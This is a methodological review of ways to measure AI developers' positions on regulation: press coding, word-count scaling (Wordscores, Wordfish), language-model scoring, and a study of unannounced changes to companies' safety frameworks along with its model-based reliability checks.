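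Coders of news can also disagree about whether an article contains a statement at all. In Adendorf and Florczak's study, three people coded each article and noted how confident they were. The researchers kept a statement if all three had coded it identically, if two had done so and were both at least somewhat confident, or if only one had coded it but was fully confident. The last rule keeps statements that two coders missed, but it can also let in one coder's overconfident mistakes.

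### Counting each statement once

News agencies sell the same story to many newspapers, and reporters reuse striking quotations. Suppose one of Developer A's two opposing quotations appears in five more stories. If the coders count it each time, they will record five supporting statements, seven opposing and one neutral. The average falls from 0.38 to −2/13, or −0.15, and the company seems to oppose the bill although it has said nothing new. If five more stories had repeated a supportive quotation instead, the average would have risen to 0.62.

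The standard form of political claims analysis avoids this by coding a claim once, even if it appears in several articles on the same day or in consecutive issues. The core sentence approach counts every appearance. Helbling and Tresch point out that dropping repeats makes an issue look less salient, so the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A simple solution is to give each statement one row, with a column for the number of articles that carried it. The researcher can then use the rows to measure position and the column to measure press attention.

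Software doesn't catch every duplicate article. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) collected 1,189 articles from 2025 through a media database that filters out similar items. When they read the articles, they still found 83 duplicates among the 581 that were relevant to their study, about one in seven.

Coders also need a rule for repeated statements. If an executive gives the same answer at two hearings a month apart, coders should count two statements, because the company chose to take the position again. A newspaper's reprint of the first answer a month later does not count as a new statement. Coders should therefore record both the date the company made a statement and the date the newspaper printed it.

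### How much usable text a sample contains

A large collection of articles can contain very few statements worth coding. In *Contending Frames*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used keywords to look for four "frames", or ways of presenting AI: as an international or commercial competition, as killer robots, as the end of work and as an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, contained any of them. Imbrie and colleagues conclude that more than 95% of the articles described the activities of AI companies without using any of these frames. Many were straightforward financial reports.

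The search probably missed some articles. The researchers checked a sample of 250 and found six that arguably should have counted. If that rate held for all the articles without a frame, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. Even then, only about 5% of articles would have contained a frame.

About 43% of the articles in the collection that mentioned AI came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases rather than journalism. A press release belongs with the company's documents because it contains the company's own words. Including it in a press sample would make the two sources agree simply because both contained the company's statements.

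The 2.6% shows why researchers should test the yield before they hire coders, although it is a figure for frames and doesn't measure how many articles contain a developer's view of a bill. At that rate, 2,000 articles would produce 52 usable ones, or about ten for each of five developers. A narrower search can have a much higher yield. Vestergaard and colleagues required a mention of AI in the headline or opening lines, a business term and a link to Denmark, and 42% of their articles were relevant after removing duplicates. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a search for a company's name together with a bill's number or nickname, though this would miss stories that describe the bill without naming it.

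### Who speaks in news about AI

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on whose views of AI appear in the press, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (*Frontiers in Communication*). They collected 2,594 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence between 14 November 2020 and 17 November 2022, from one quality paper and one tabloid in each of Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of the articles, assigned each interpretation to one of six frames and recorded who voiced it. In a test on 110 articles, chance-corrected agreement between coders was 0.70 for the frame and 0.72 for the speaker, which is adequate but not high.

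A computer analysed the same coverage in two steps. One program listed the people and organisations that appeared as the subjects of sentences, and the researchers sorted these into types. Another grouped words into topics with a positive, negative or neutral tone, and the researchers matched the topics to the frames. The two methods gave very different pictures of who was speaking:

| Type of speaker | Human coders | Computer |
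|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

Zai and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the computer's inability to distinguish people who speak from people who are only mentioned. In a sentence such as "The minister visited a chip factory", the minister is the subject but expresses no view of AI. The computer can also miss journalists, who interpret events throughout their articles without naming themselves. The study's report of no significant difference between the two sets of shares must be a mistake, because its test statistic (a chi-square of 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom) is four times the usual threshold for significance.

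In the human results, nearly two thirds of the interpretations came from journalists, so a study that attributed everything in an article about a company to that company would measure mostly journalists' views. Business speakers supplied a little over a third of the remaining interpretations.

Under both methods, the most common of the six frames was progress, meaning AI's practical benefits and dangers, and the least common was ethics. Human coders rated views of AI's progress and economic consequences as mostly favourable, while the computer rated them as mostly unfavourable. According to Zai and colleagues, the program classified tone from combinations of words without accounting for their context. An article about AI that detects cancer early could therefore be classified as unfavourable because it contains many words about disease.

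In the human coding, business and political speakers were the most enthusiastic about AI, and civil society speakers, such as campaign groups and citizens, were the most critical. These positions concern whether AI is good or bad, not how strictly the law should regulate it. The coders put calls for regulation in a separate frame, public accountability, which they did not divide into support and opposition. The study also groups all businesses together and ends two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Its results therefore can't be used to measure any developer's support for binding rules, though a researcher could adapt the coding scheme to do so by recording company names and whether each statement supports or opposes regulation.

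### Coding influence instead of positions

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) codes news articles for what companies do to influence regulation. It defines regulatory capture broadly, as industry steering regulation towards its own benefit instead of the public's, and lists 27 mechanisms that make capture possible, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, hyping technology and disregarding existing laws. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 articles.

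That total measures how often the mechanisms appeared in the selected articles. It doesn't measure which policies the companies wanted, because the codes don't record whether a company sought stricter or weaker rules. The study defines lobbying as communication meant to influence decisions or create favourable positions, which could cover a request for either. The total also doesn't measure how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure its extent.

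The study comes closer to measuring developers' positions when it records the arguments used to justify capture, which appeared in 49 of the articles. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16. But the published results don't break these arguments down by company, and public officials sometimes made them too ("Government adopting industry framing" is one of the 27 mechanisms).

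How often lobbying appeared in the coverage depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 articles from a collection that experts had built while discussing capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The experts had probably saved the stories that illustrated capture best, while Reuters also covered routine announcements.

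The coding was difficult too. Two people read each article separately, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. They then resolved their differences by discussion. One annotator had coded a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, but the team dropped the code after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Recording whether a company supports a named bill is easier, because coders don't have to decide whether the company's behaviour is improper.

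### What reporters find and what they leave out

The best reason to use press coverage is that it includes what companies leave out of their documents. Party manifestos present a united party and generally avoid sensitive subjects, as Helbling and Tresch point out, whereas newspapers report internal disputes and name the people involved. Newspapers also publish daily, so researchers can follow changes over weeks. For AI developers, the press might report a leaked memo opposing a bill that the company praises in public, or a private request to a regulator.

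However, much of this material does not quote the company. If an unnamed official tells a reporter that Developer A's lobbyists asked for a veto, the official is describing the company's conduct. Adding this account to the average as another −1 would mix what the company said with what someone else said it did, but discarding it would lose the most valuable part of the coverage. It is better to record it separately as reported conduct, along with the type of source and whether the company denied the story.

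Selection by newsworthiness is a more serious problem, because careful coding can't remove it. Suppose Developer A makes 100 statements about a bill, 70 in favour (coded +1) and 30 against (coded −1), for a true average of 0.40. If newspapers quote one in ten of the supportive statements and one in three of the opposing ones, because conflict makes a better story, coders will find seven in favour and ten against, for an average of −0.18. Reading more newspapers won't help if they all prefer conflict.

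The problem seems smaller for political parties. Helbling and Tresch found that the press affected how much attention issues received but did not noticeably distort parties' positions on European integration, as long as coders left out editorials and journalists' own arguments. This may not apply to AI developers, because a party in an election campaign has many chances to correct a misleading impression, while a developer's view of a state bill may appear in only a few articles. Helbling and Tresch also note that technical issues rarely reach the news. Reporters may cover a company's demand for a veto and ignore its detailed comments on audit rules, which are often a better guide to what it would accept.

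Prominent people also get more attention. Imbrie and colleagues found that political leaders and the heads of technology companies were mentioned most often in articles with one of their frames. Elon Musk appeared most often in articles about killer robots. A developer with a famous chief executive may therefore have hundreds of quotations, mostly from that person, while a developer with a little-known one may have too few to average. Capping the number of statements from any one speaker would reduce the imbalance, but it wouldn't help with developers who have too few quotations.

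Language limits the sample further. Imbrie and colleagues searched English-language articles from American sources, and Zai and colleagues used English and German newspapers partly because their coders had to understand the articles fully. With either design, most coverage of DeepSeek or Mistral would come from foreign reporters, who may have translated a quotation or taken it from another newspaper. Coders who read Chinese or French could use the domestic press instead, but researchers would need to test whether they apply the codes the same way as the English-speaking coders.

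Researchers can estimate some of these effects by comparing the news with a company's own publications. They would list every statement that Developer A published about the bill, then check which ones the newspapers quoted. If the newspapers quoted opposing statements three times as often as supportive ones, researchers could give each supportive quotation three times the weight. This correction would work only for public statements, since nobody has a complete list of what a company's lobbyists said in private.

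## Placing and coding texts by computer

Hand coding takes so much work that other researchers rarely repeat it. By about 2000, coders for the Manifesto Project had read 2,347 programmes by 632 parties. Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) wrote in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* that it was easy to see why no other team had checked or replicated the results. Coders' results also varied. When 39 trained coders worked on one standard text, their results correlated with the official coding at 0.72 on average and at only 0.34 in the worst case.

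Researchers have tried to save this labour with Wordscores, Wordfish and language models. Wordscores and Wordfish place texts by counting words, without regard to meaning. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process whole passages and apply written instructions to them. All three have done well in at least some tests on party texts. The most detailed example for AI developers is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which used language models to help code the changes in the companies' safety frameworks.

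### Wordscores

Wordscores, the method that Laver and colleagues proposed, starts from "reference texts" whose positions the researcher knows or assumes. The computer gives each word the average position of the reference texts that contain it, weighted by how often the word appears in each. It then scores a new text by averaging the scores of its words.

Laver and colleagues illustrate this with the word "choice", which appears 10 times per 10,000 words in Text A (position −1) and 30 times per 10,000 in Text B (position +1). Someone who comes across "choice" in one of these texts has a 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, chance of reading A and a 75% chance of reading B. The word's score is therefore 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5. The second word in this table is invented:

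| Word | Per 10,000 words in A | Per 10,000 words in B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "choice" | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "equality" | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.6 |

If a new text uses "choice" 30 times and "equality" 10 times, and the reference texts contain none of its other words, its score is (30 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.6)/40, or about 0.23. That puts it slightly on B's side.

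Real texts also contain many words that everyone uses equally often, such as "the". These words score 0 here, the midpoint between A and B. With 60 of them added, the new text's score falls to 9/100, or 0.09. Such words pull every text's raw score toward 0, so the scores bunch together. Laver and colleagues therefore stretch the new texts' scores until they are as spread out as those of the reference texts, but recommend always reporting the raw scores too.

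That advice matters more with few texts. Suppose two companies hold nearly the same view and their letters score 0.09 and 0.05. Stretching these scores to the same spread as reference texts at −1 and +1 gives 1.07 and −0.93, which makes the companies look like opponents.

Laver and colleagues also calculate a standard error from how much the word scores vary within a text. It is 0.03 in the 100-word example, and would be half that in a text four times as long with the same mix of words. The calculation treats each word as separate evidence, which makes the standard error too small because words often come in set phrases. For example, a lobbyist who writes "patchwork" will usually write "of state laws" next.

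Choosing the reference texts takes the most judgement. Laver and colleagues advise using texts that are the same kind of document as the new ones, cover both ends of the dimension and contain as many different words as possible. They scored the British manifestos of 1997 using those of 1992 as reference texts, with positions from expert surveys. For a parliamentary debate on a no-confidence motion, they assumed that the leaders of the government and the opposition stood at opposite ends.

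A researcher could make the same assumption about developers' letters to legislators. OpenAI headed its letter on SB 1047 "OPPOSE" and its letter on SB 1119 "SUPPORT", so their positions are clear. But SB 1119 concerned children who use chatbots, so Wordscores would treat "children" as a word of support and make any letter about child safety seem friendlier to regulation than it was. Using two companies' letters about one bill would avoid this, but Wordscores would then also score each company's name and favourite phrases.

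### Wordfish

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, developed a method that needs no reference texts and used it to place German parties from 1990 to 2005. Wordfish requires only a table of how often each word appears in each text. It treats every count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the mean, and assumes that

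log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

The terms are:

- λᵢⱼ, the number of times word *j* should appear in text *i*.
- αᵢ, the text effect, which is larger for longer texts.
- ψⱼ, the word effect, which is larger for common words.
- βⱼ, the word's weight, or how strongly its use depends on position and in which direction.
- θᵢ, the text's position, which is what the researcher wants to know.

If the text and word effects for "patchwork" add up to 2 and its weight is 0.5, a text at position 1 should contain the word about 12 times (e^2.5), and an equally long text at −1 about 4.5 times (e^1.5). A word such as "the" would have a weight near zero, so position would hardly affect its count. The researcher doesn't know any of these values in advance, so the software searches for the combination that makes the observed counts most likely.

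The resulting scale has no labels, so the researcher has to work out what it measures, usually by looking at the words with the largest weights. She also has to decide which end is which, because reversing the sign of every weight and every position fits the data equally well.

In *austin*, a software package for both word-count methods, Lowe admits that they depend on "heroic assumptions" about language. The methods assume that texts differ along only one dimension, that words occur independently once the position is fixed, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. *Wordkrill* (2025) extends Wordfish to several dimensions, which relaxes the first assumption but gives the researcher more dimensions to interpret.

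### A test on long and short manifestos

Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues (2015), in *Computers, coders, and voters*, tried both methods on 254 Danish and German manifestos from 33 elections. They compared the left–right order of the parties at each election with the order according to experts, voters and hand coding. The averages for experts were:

| | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a manifesto | 1,232 words | 10,306 words |
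| Wordscores' correlation with experts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wordfish's correlation with experts | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Wordfish worked for the long German texts but failed for the short Danish ones, and comparisons with voters and hand coding gave much the same result. To find out why, Hjorth and colleagues cut the German manifestos to about the Danish length by sampling words at random, which removed roughly half of the German advantage. They attribute the rest to German parties' more ideological vocabulary. They advise using Wordscores if the positions of some texts are already known, and Wordfish only if the texts are long and politically charged.

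### Why developers' documents are difficult for these methods

Most of what developers write about regulation is short and uses little politically charged language. A letter to a governor is probably closer in length to a Danish party manifesto than to a German one, and company lawyers have reasons to keep the wording mild.

There are also very few developers. In a Wordfish analysis of twelve safety frameworks, each word's weight depends on just twelve counts, and a word that only one company uses will separate that company from all the others. Anthropic calls its risk thresholds "AI Safety Levels", while Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". The main dimension could therefore separate Anthropic from everyone else and have little to do with how strict the frameworks are. Deleting such terms before the analysis would help, but the researcher has to choose which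 ones. *The Nuts and Bolts of Party Congress Research*, which examines speeches and party documents from four countries, concludes that choices in preparing texts affect how consistent and reliable the estimates are.

Legal vocabulary causes the opposite problem by making companies look alike. Developers now write frameworks partly to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and borrow terms from both. Zhu found that one commitment in Anthropic's separate compliance framework follows the wording of the California law almost exactly. If a company that had fought the law copied the same passage, word counts would place the two companies closer together. A company could also appear to change its position between 2025 and 2026 when only its legal obligations had changed.

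Even with plenty of text, word counts can't distinguish some opposite positions. "We urge the governor to sign this bill, not veto it" contains the same words as "We urge the governor to veto this bill, not sign it."

The strongest pattern in word counts may reflect something other than position. If a researcher combines blog posts with replies to consultations, the biggest difference will probably be between informal and formal writing, and a company that mostly blogs will end up at one end of the scale. In *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text*, an analysis of votes and speech in the United States Senate produced one ideological dimension and another that reflected senators' leadership roles. Proksch and Slapin (2010), in *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches*, were surprised when a Wordfish analysis of national parties' speeches conflicted with studies of their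 votes.

Topics can have the same effect, because a letter about child safety and a letter about export controls share little vocabulary. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) deal with this in parliamentary speeches by scaling each debate separately and then combining the results, which works because enough legislators speak in more than one debate. Researchers could scale AI developers' letters on each bill in the same way, but a bill may attract letters from only four or five developers. Däubler and Benoit apply a variant of Wordfish to the Manifesto Project's hand-coded categories instead of to words. That would suit developers' documents better, though people would have to code them first.

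### Asking a language model and averaging the answers

Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave language models one sentence or tweet at a time and asked where it stood, for example from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The instructions for tweets told the model to answer "NA" if the text had no political content. Le Mens and Gallego then averaged the numerical answers for each politician, manifesto or speech. They compared the results with four benchmarks:

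| Texts | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of the US Congress | Ratings by 597 paid participants |
| 100 tweets by each of 98 senators | The senators' votes |
| 18 British manifestos | Political scientists' coding of each sentence |
| 36 speeches to the European Parliament in ten languages | Crowd workers' coding of translations |

The best models' estimates correlated with these benchmarks at more than 0.90. On single tweets, they were about as accurate as the average of four or more human coders, and coding all the tweets cost $1.50 instead of £1,626. All 899 tweets were posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have been trained on them. The Senate result is particularly useful because its benchmark is based on what the senators did rather than on how other people interpreted their words.

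A model that recognised only each senator's party would also achieve a high overall correlation, so Le Mens and Gallego checked the order of senators within each party. The best models still did well. A study of AI developers would need a similar check. Language models were probably trained on a lot of commentary about OpenAI and Anthropic, and a model that recognises the sender of a letter might score the company's reputation instead of the text. A researcher could replace company and product names with neutral labels, or submit the same sentence several times under different companies' names and see whether the score changes.

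Averaging can also hide what a letter is for. In this invented example, 0 means that the sentence opposes a testing bill and 100 that it supports one:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "We share the sponsor's commitment to safe AI." | 70 |
| "Independent testing can be valuable." | 80 |
| "We thank the committee for its time." | NA |
| "We ask the governor to veto this bill." | 0 |

The average is a neutral 50, although the company has asked for a veto. Polite letters to legislators often have this structure, so the problem could be common.

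In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) have models consider the document as a whole. A model first writes a 300- to 400-word summary of what a manifesto says about one issue, then places the summary on a seven-point scale. A good summary of the invented letter would mention the request for a veto, and the letter would probably score near the bottom of the scale. When they left out the summaries, the results were substantially worse. Small changes in the wording of the scoring instructions made little difference.

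Benoit and colleagues applied the method to 235 manifestos in 21 languages, covering six issues, and averaged the answers of three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The averages correlated highly with expert surveys. That agreement may partly result from the sample summaries, paired with the experts' scores, that the researchers also gave the models.

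In March 2026, Benoit and colleagues published a summary of the article with the claim in its heading that language models can locate positions "Better Than Experts". A correlation with experts' ratings can't show that, because the experts' ratings are the benchmark. Benoit and colleagues' analysis of 23 coalition agreements is more relevant to the claim. Standard theories predict that a coalition's agreed policy will fall between the positions of its member parties. The models' estimates fitted such theories better than hand-coded ones did, which is evidence that the models can outperform trained coders, at least if the theories are right.

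### What a study of developers would still have to check

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these tests. The replacements are probably at least as good at reading manifestos, but a researcher would have to check again, because the same instructions can give different answers in a new version. Benoit and colleagues saw small differences between runs even with settings that should make the output repeatable. Le Mens and Gallego recommend open models when those models are accurate enough, because anyone can keep a copy and repeat the analysis.

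A model that codes party manifestos accurately may not do as well on AI developers' letters. Researchers can check party scores against decades of expert surveys and hand coding, but no such benchmark exists for AI companies. They would have to make one, for instance by having two people code a few hundred randomly chosen passages without seeing the model's answers.

Like experts, a model also needs a way to say that the evidence is insufficient. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, used Claude to code their interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They submitted each transcript separately and let the model answer "unsure". On whether companies would publicly release AI that could speed up AI research, five of the 25 had expressed no clear view. (The answers were the researchers'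 own, not their employers' positions.)

### Silent changes to safety frameworks

SaferAI's scores describe each safety framework at one point in time. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how the frameworks change and how much of that change the companies' own explanations cover. The study covers all twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, seven of which had released at least two labelled versions.

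The unit of analysis is the commitment, which can be as firm as "we must" or as weak as "we may". For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu traced each commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. "Relocated" means that the commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments. The resulting dataset has 710 rows.

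A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement:

| Code | What the company's account contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The change and its direction | Meta's changelog says that models reaching its "high" risk threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
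| Partially announced | The commitment or its general type, but not what changed or in which direction | Microsoft mentions "adjusting" the timing of its framework reviews, which went from every six months to at least every twelve |
| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. The lenient version counts only silent changes, and the strict version adds partially announced ones. Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account, and these eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Zhu coded 118 as silent and 134 as partially announced, so the lenient rate is 30% and the strict rate is 64%.

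| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

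The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. It therefore has no rate, and a ranking of companies by this measure would leave it out even though it explained the least.

The rate also depends on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company relaxes three related commitments and mentions none of them, Zhu counts three silent changes, although a reader might see them as one. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

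Longer explanations don't necessarily cover more changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partially announced. A redline is more complete because it marks every edit in the text. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked the redline for the move from 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose fully described only three.

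### What the study adds about developers' commitments

Researchers who rely on a company's announcements can date its retreat from a commitment later than it began. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its unilateral promise to pause, but Zhu found that it had already weakened the original promise in October 2024 without mentioning this in the changelog. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic had committed to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever it couldn't comply with the required safety procedures. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". A narrower promise to pause training, tied to security standards, remained in version 2.2.

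Companies can also change a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that had replaced earlier ones under the same label or web address. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta deleted the words "match or" from a statement of which models its framework covers, so the framework no longer applied to models that only matched the most advanced ones. Researchers who code these documents should keep dated copies.

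Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, including xAI's. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Under the codebook, a commitment that became stronger in some respects and weaker in others counted as weakened. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes, so the figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole became 75% weaker, or even that most changes were for the worse. Some additions may only replace something the company removed. Neither figure weights changes by importance, so abandoning a promise to pause counts the same as postponing a review.

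Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finding therefore depends on the changes that Zhu coded as partially announced, and it is less convincing because that code is not easy to apply.

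### The reliability checks

Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, did the first round of coding using Zhu's codebook. For each row, it quoted the passages from both versions and gave a reason for its codes. Software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, but not that the codes were correct. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 found one error.

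Zhu ran three sets of checks. The same model coded all the commitments three more times without seeing the earlier codes, and new copies of it coded 249 disputed rows. Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of fifty rows. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The last column includes only changes where the coder had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent.

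| Comparison | Was the change material? | Was it announced? |
|---|---|---|
| The three repeat runs with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.76–0.80 |
| The repeat runs with Zhu's final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.70–0.71 |
| New copies with Zhu's codes, disputed rows | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 with Zhu's final codes | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with Zhu's final codes | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

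The coders agreed on 93% of those rows, so the alpha of 0.43 is not alarming. It is low only because nearly all the changes were material.

The values of 0.59 and 0.60 are more serious because they fall below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. They also come from only 33 rows, so the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. If a company writes that it has made its safeguard requirements "less prescriptive", coders can reasonably differ over whether it has announced relaxing a particular safeguard.

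These disagreements had little effect on the strict rate. In the fifty-row sample it was 58% under Zhu's codes, 52% under one model's and 55% under the other's. The lenient rate was much less stable, and stood at 53% before the repeat runs. Those runs used "partially announced" far more often than Zhu had, so Zhu re-examined every disputed row and recoded more than eighty changes from "silent" to "partially announced". After a further round of corrections, the lenient rate was 30%. The documents hadn't changed, so almost all of the drop came from reinterpreting what counts as a mention. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it treats both codes as silence.

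The re-examination also raised the agreement between Zhu's codes and the repeat runs from about 0.70 to 0.85 over all rows. That increase isn't independent confirmation, because Zhu had gone back to the rows where the runs disagreed and often adopted their answer.

### Why agreement between related models is not validity

Every coder in these checks was a Claude model, and Zhu acknowledges that no human coded independently of the author. Models from one company are likely to share training data and methods, so they may misread a passage in the same way. Their agreement shows that the instructions produce consistent results with this family of models, but not that the results are correct.

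Suppose a company makes 100 material changes, 50 of them silent. Two related models both mistake vague phrases such as "refined our processes" for announcements, and wrongly code the same 20 silent changes as announced. They disagree on two other changes and agree on the rest. Alpha is high, at about 0.95, but both models report that about 30% of the changes are silent when the true figure is 50%. Adding a third model that makes the same mistake would make the wrong figure look even more reliable. Experts who share a mistaken impression of a company create the same problem, but it may be harder to notice with models, since three models can look like three independent sources.

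Zhu's figures are consistent with a habit shared by the models. On whether changes had been announced, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with each other at 0.79 but with Zhu at only about 0.60. The models may have shared a misreading of the codebook that Zhu avoided, or they may have understood it correctly while Zhu, who wrote it, applied it unusually. With 33 rows, some of the gap may also be chance. Coding the same rows with more Claude models couldn't settle which explanation is right.

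There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Claude models helped to code Anthropic's documents. Anthropic's two revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes, or 42%. The results are unflattering to the company, since 93% of the existing commitments that changed materially in version 3.0 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Leaving Anthropic out would raise the overall strict rate only from 64% to 66%. On the lenient reading, however, Anthropic's rate is 24% and the other companies' combined rate is 35%. Anthropic may have explained its changes better, or the models may have coded its vague explanations more leniently than those of other companies. The published checks can't show which, because the only coder who wasn't a Claude model was Zhu, who reviewed the models' work.

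Adding a model from another developer would help, though it might make some of the same errors because it learned from much of the same public text. Independent human coders would be better. Zhu has published the fifty-row sample with its instructions so that others can code it. Two people who hadn't seen the existing codes could start with that sample, with company names removed where possible, and then code a larger sample of the changes where the choice was between announced and partially announced. If they agreed with each other but not with the models, researchers would have good reason to distrust the models' codes. If they disagreed with each other, the codebook would need a clearer rule about what counts as an announcement.

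## Whether the methods agree

If experts, coders and newspapers all put an organisation in about the same place, each method becomes easier to trust. Political scientists have compared methods this way for European parties, although Ecker and colleagues point out that few studies compare several at once. For AI developers, the public record allows only a rough comparison of five companies.

### How closely measures of party positions match

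*Crossvalidating data on party positioning on European integration* (Marks, Hooghe and colleagues, 2007) compared four sources on 65 parties: a 1999 survey of 116 experts, a 1999 voter survey, coded manifestos, and a 1996 survey in which members of parliament placed their own parties. The experts' placements correlated most strongly with the parliamentarians', at 0.87. This correlation is impressive because the parliamentarians answered a narrower question, about a common European currency.

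The table shows the correlations between expert placements and other sources in this study and two later ones. The figures for 104 parties come from Bakker and colleagues, and those that include the press come from Helbling and Tresch.

| Sample | Question | Voters | Manifestos | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 parties | European integration | 0.75 | 0.78 | – |
| 104 parties | Left–right | 0.89 | 0.58 | – |
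| 104 parties | European integration | 0.75 | 0.48 | – |
| 19 parties, election coverage | European integration | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 31 parties, general coverage | European integration | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Helbling and Tresch's samples of 31 and 45 cases include some parties twice, once in the mid-1990s and once around 2000. Repeated measurements of one party aren't independent, so these correlations are less certain than they would be with the same number of different parties.

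If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.89 means that two methods put roughly 85 of every 100 randomly chosen pairs of parties in the same order. A correlation of 0.48 means about 66, and guessing would give 50. Experts and voters therefore agree well on which of two parties is further left, but expert and manifesto scores sometimes match only moderately more often than chance on which is more pro-European.

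Hooghe and colleagues found a similar gap between surveys and manifestos. In their factor analysis of West European parties, the two manifesto scores had loadings of 0.60 and 0.65, well below those of the two expert surveys. A separate test indicated that one factor did not explain everything the four scores had in common, probably because both manifesto scores came from the same counts and shared their errors.

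These correlations also don't measure whether two methods give the same level. If coders placed every party exactly three points lower than experts did, the correlation would still be 1. For AI developers the level often matters more than the order, because a legislator wants to know whether a company supports a bill, not just whether it is more favorable to it than its rivals are.

None of these studies compared party positions with legislative votes. Researchers have compared computer-coded texts with votes, and the two matched for American senators' tweets but conflicted for speeches in the European Parliament.

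### Where agreement weakens

Experts and voters agreed more on the left–right scale than on Europe, as one would expect of a familiar scale. Agreement between experts and manifestos was mediocre on both. Bakker and colleagues suggest timing as a reason, since some of the manifestos were up to ten years older than the expert placements. Measuring how much of the gap came from the manifestos' age would require recent manifestos for the same parties.

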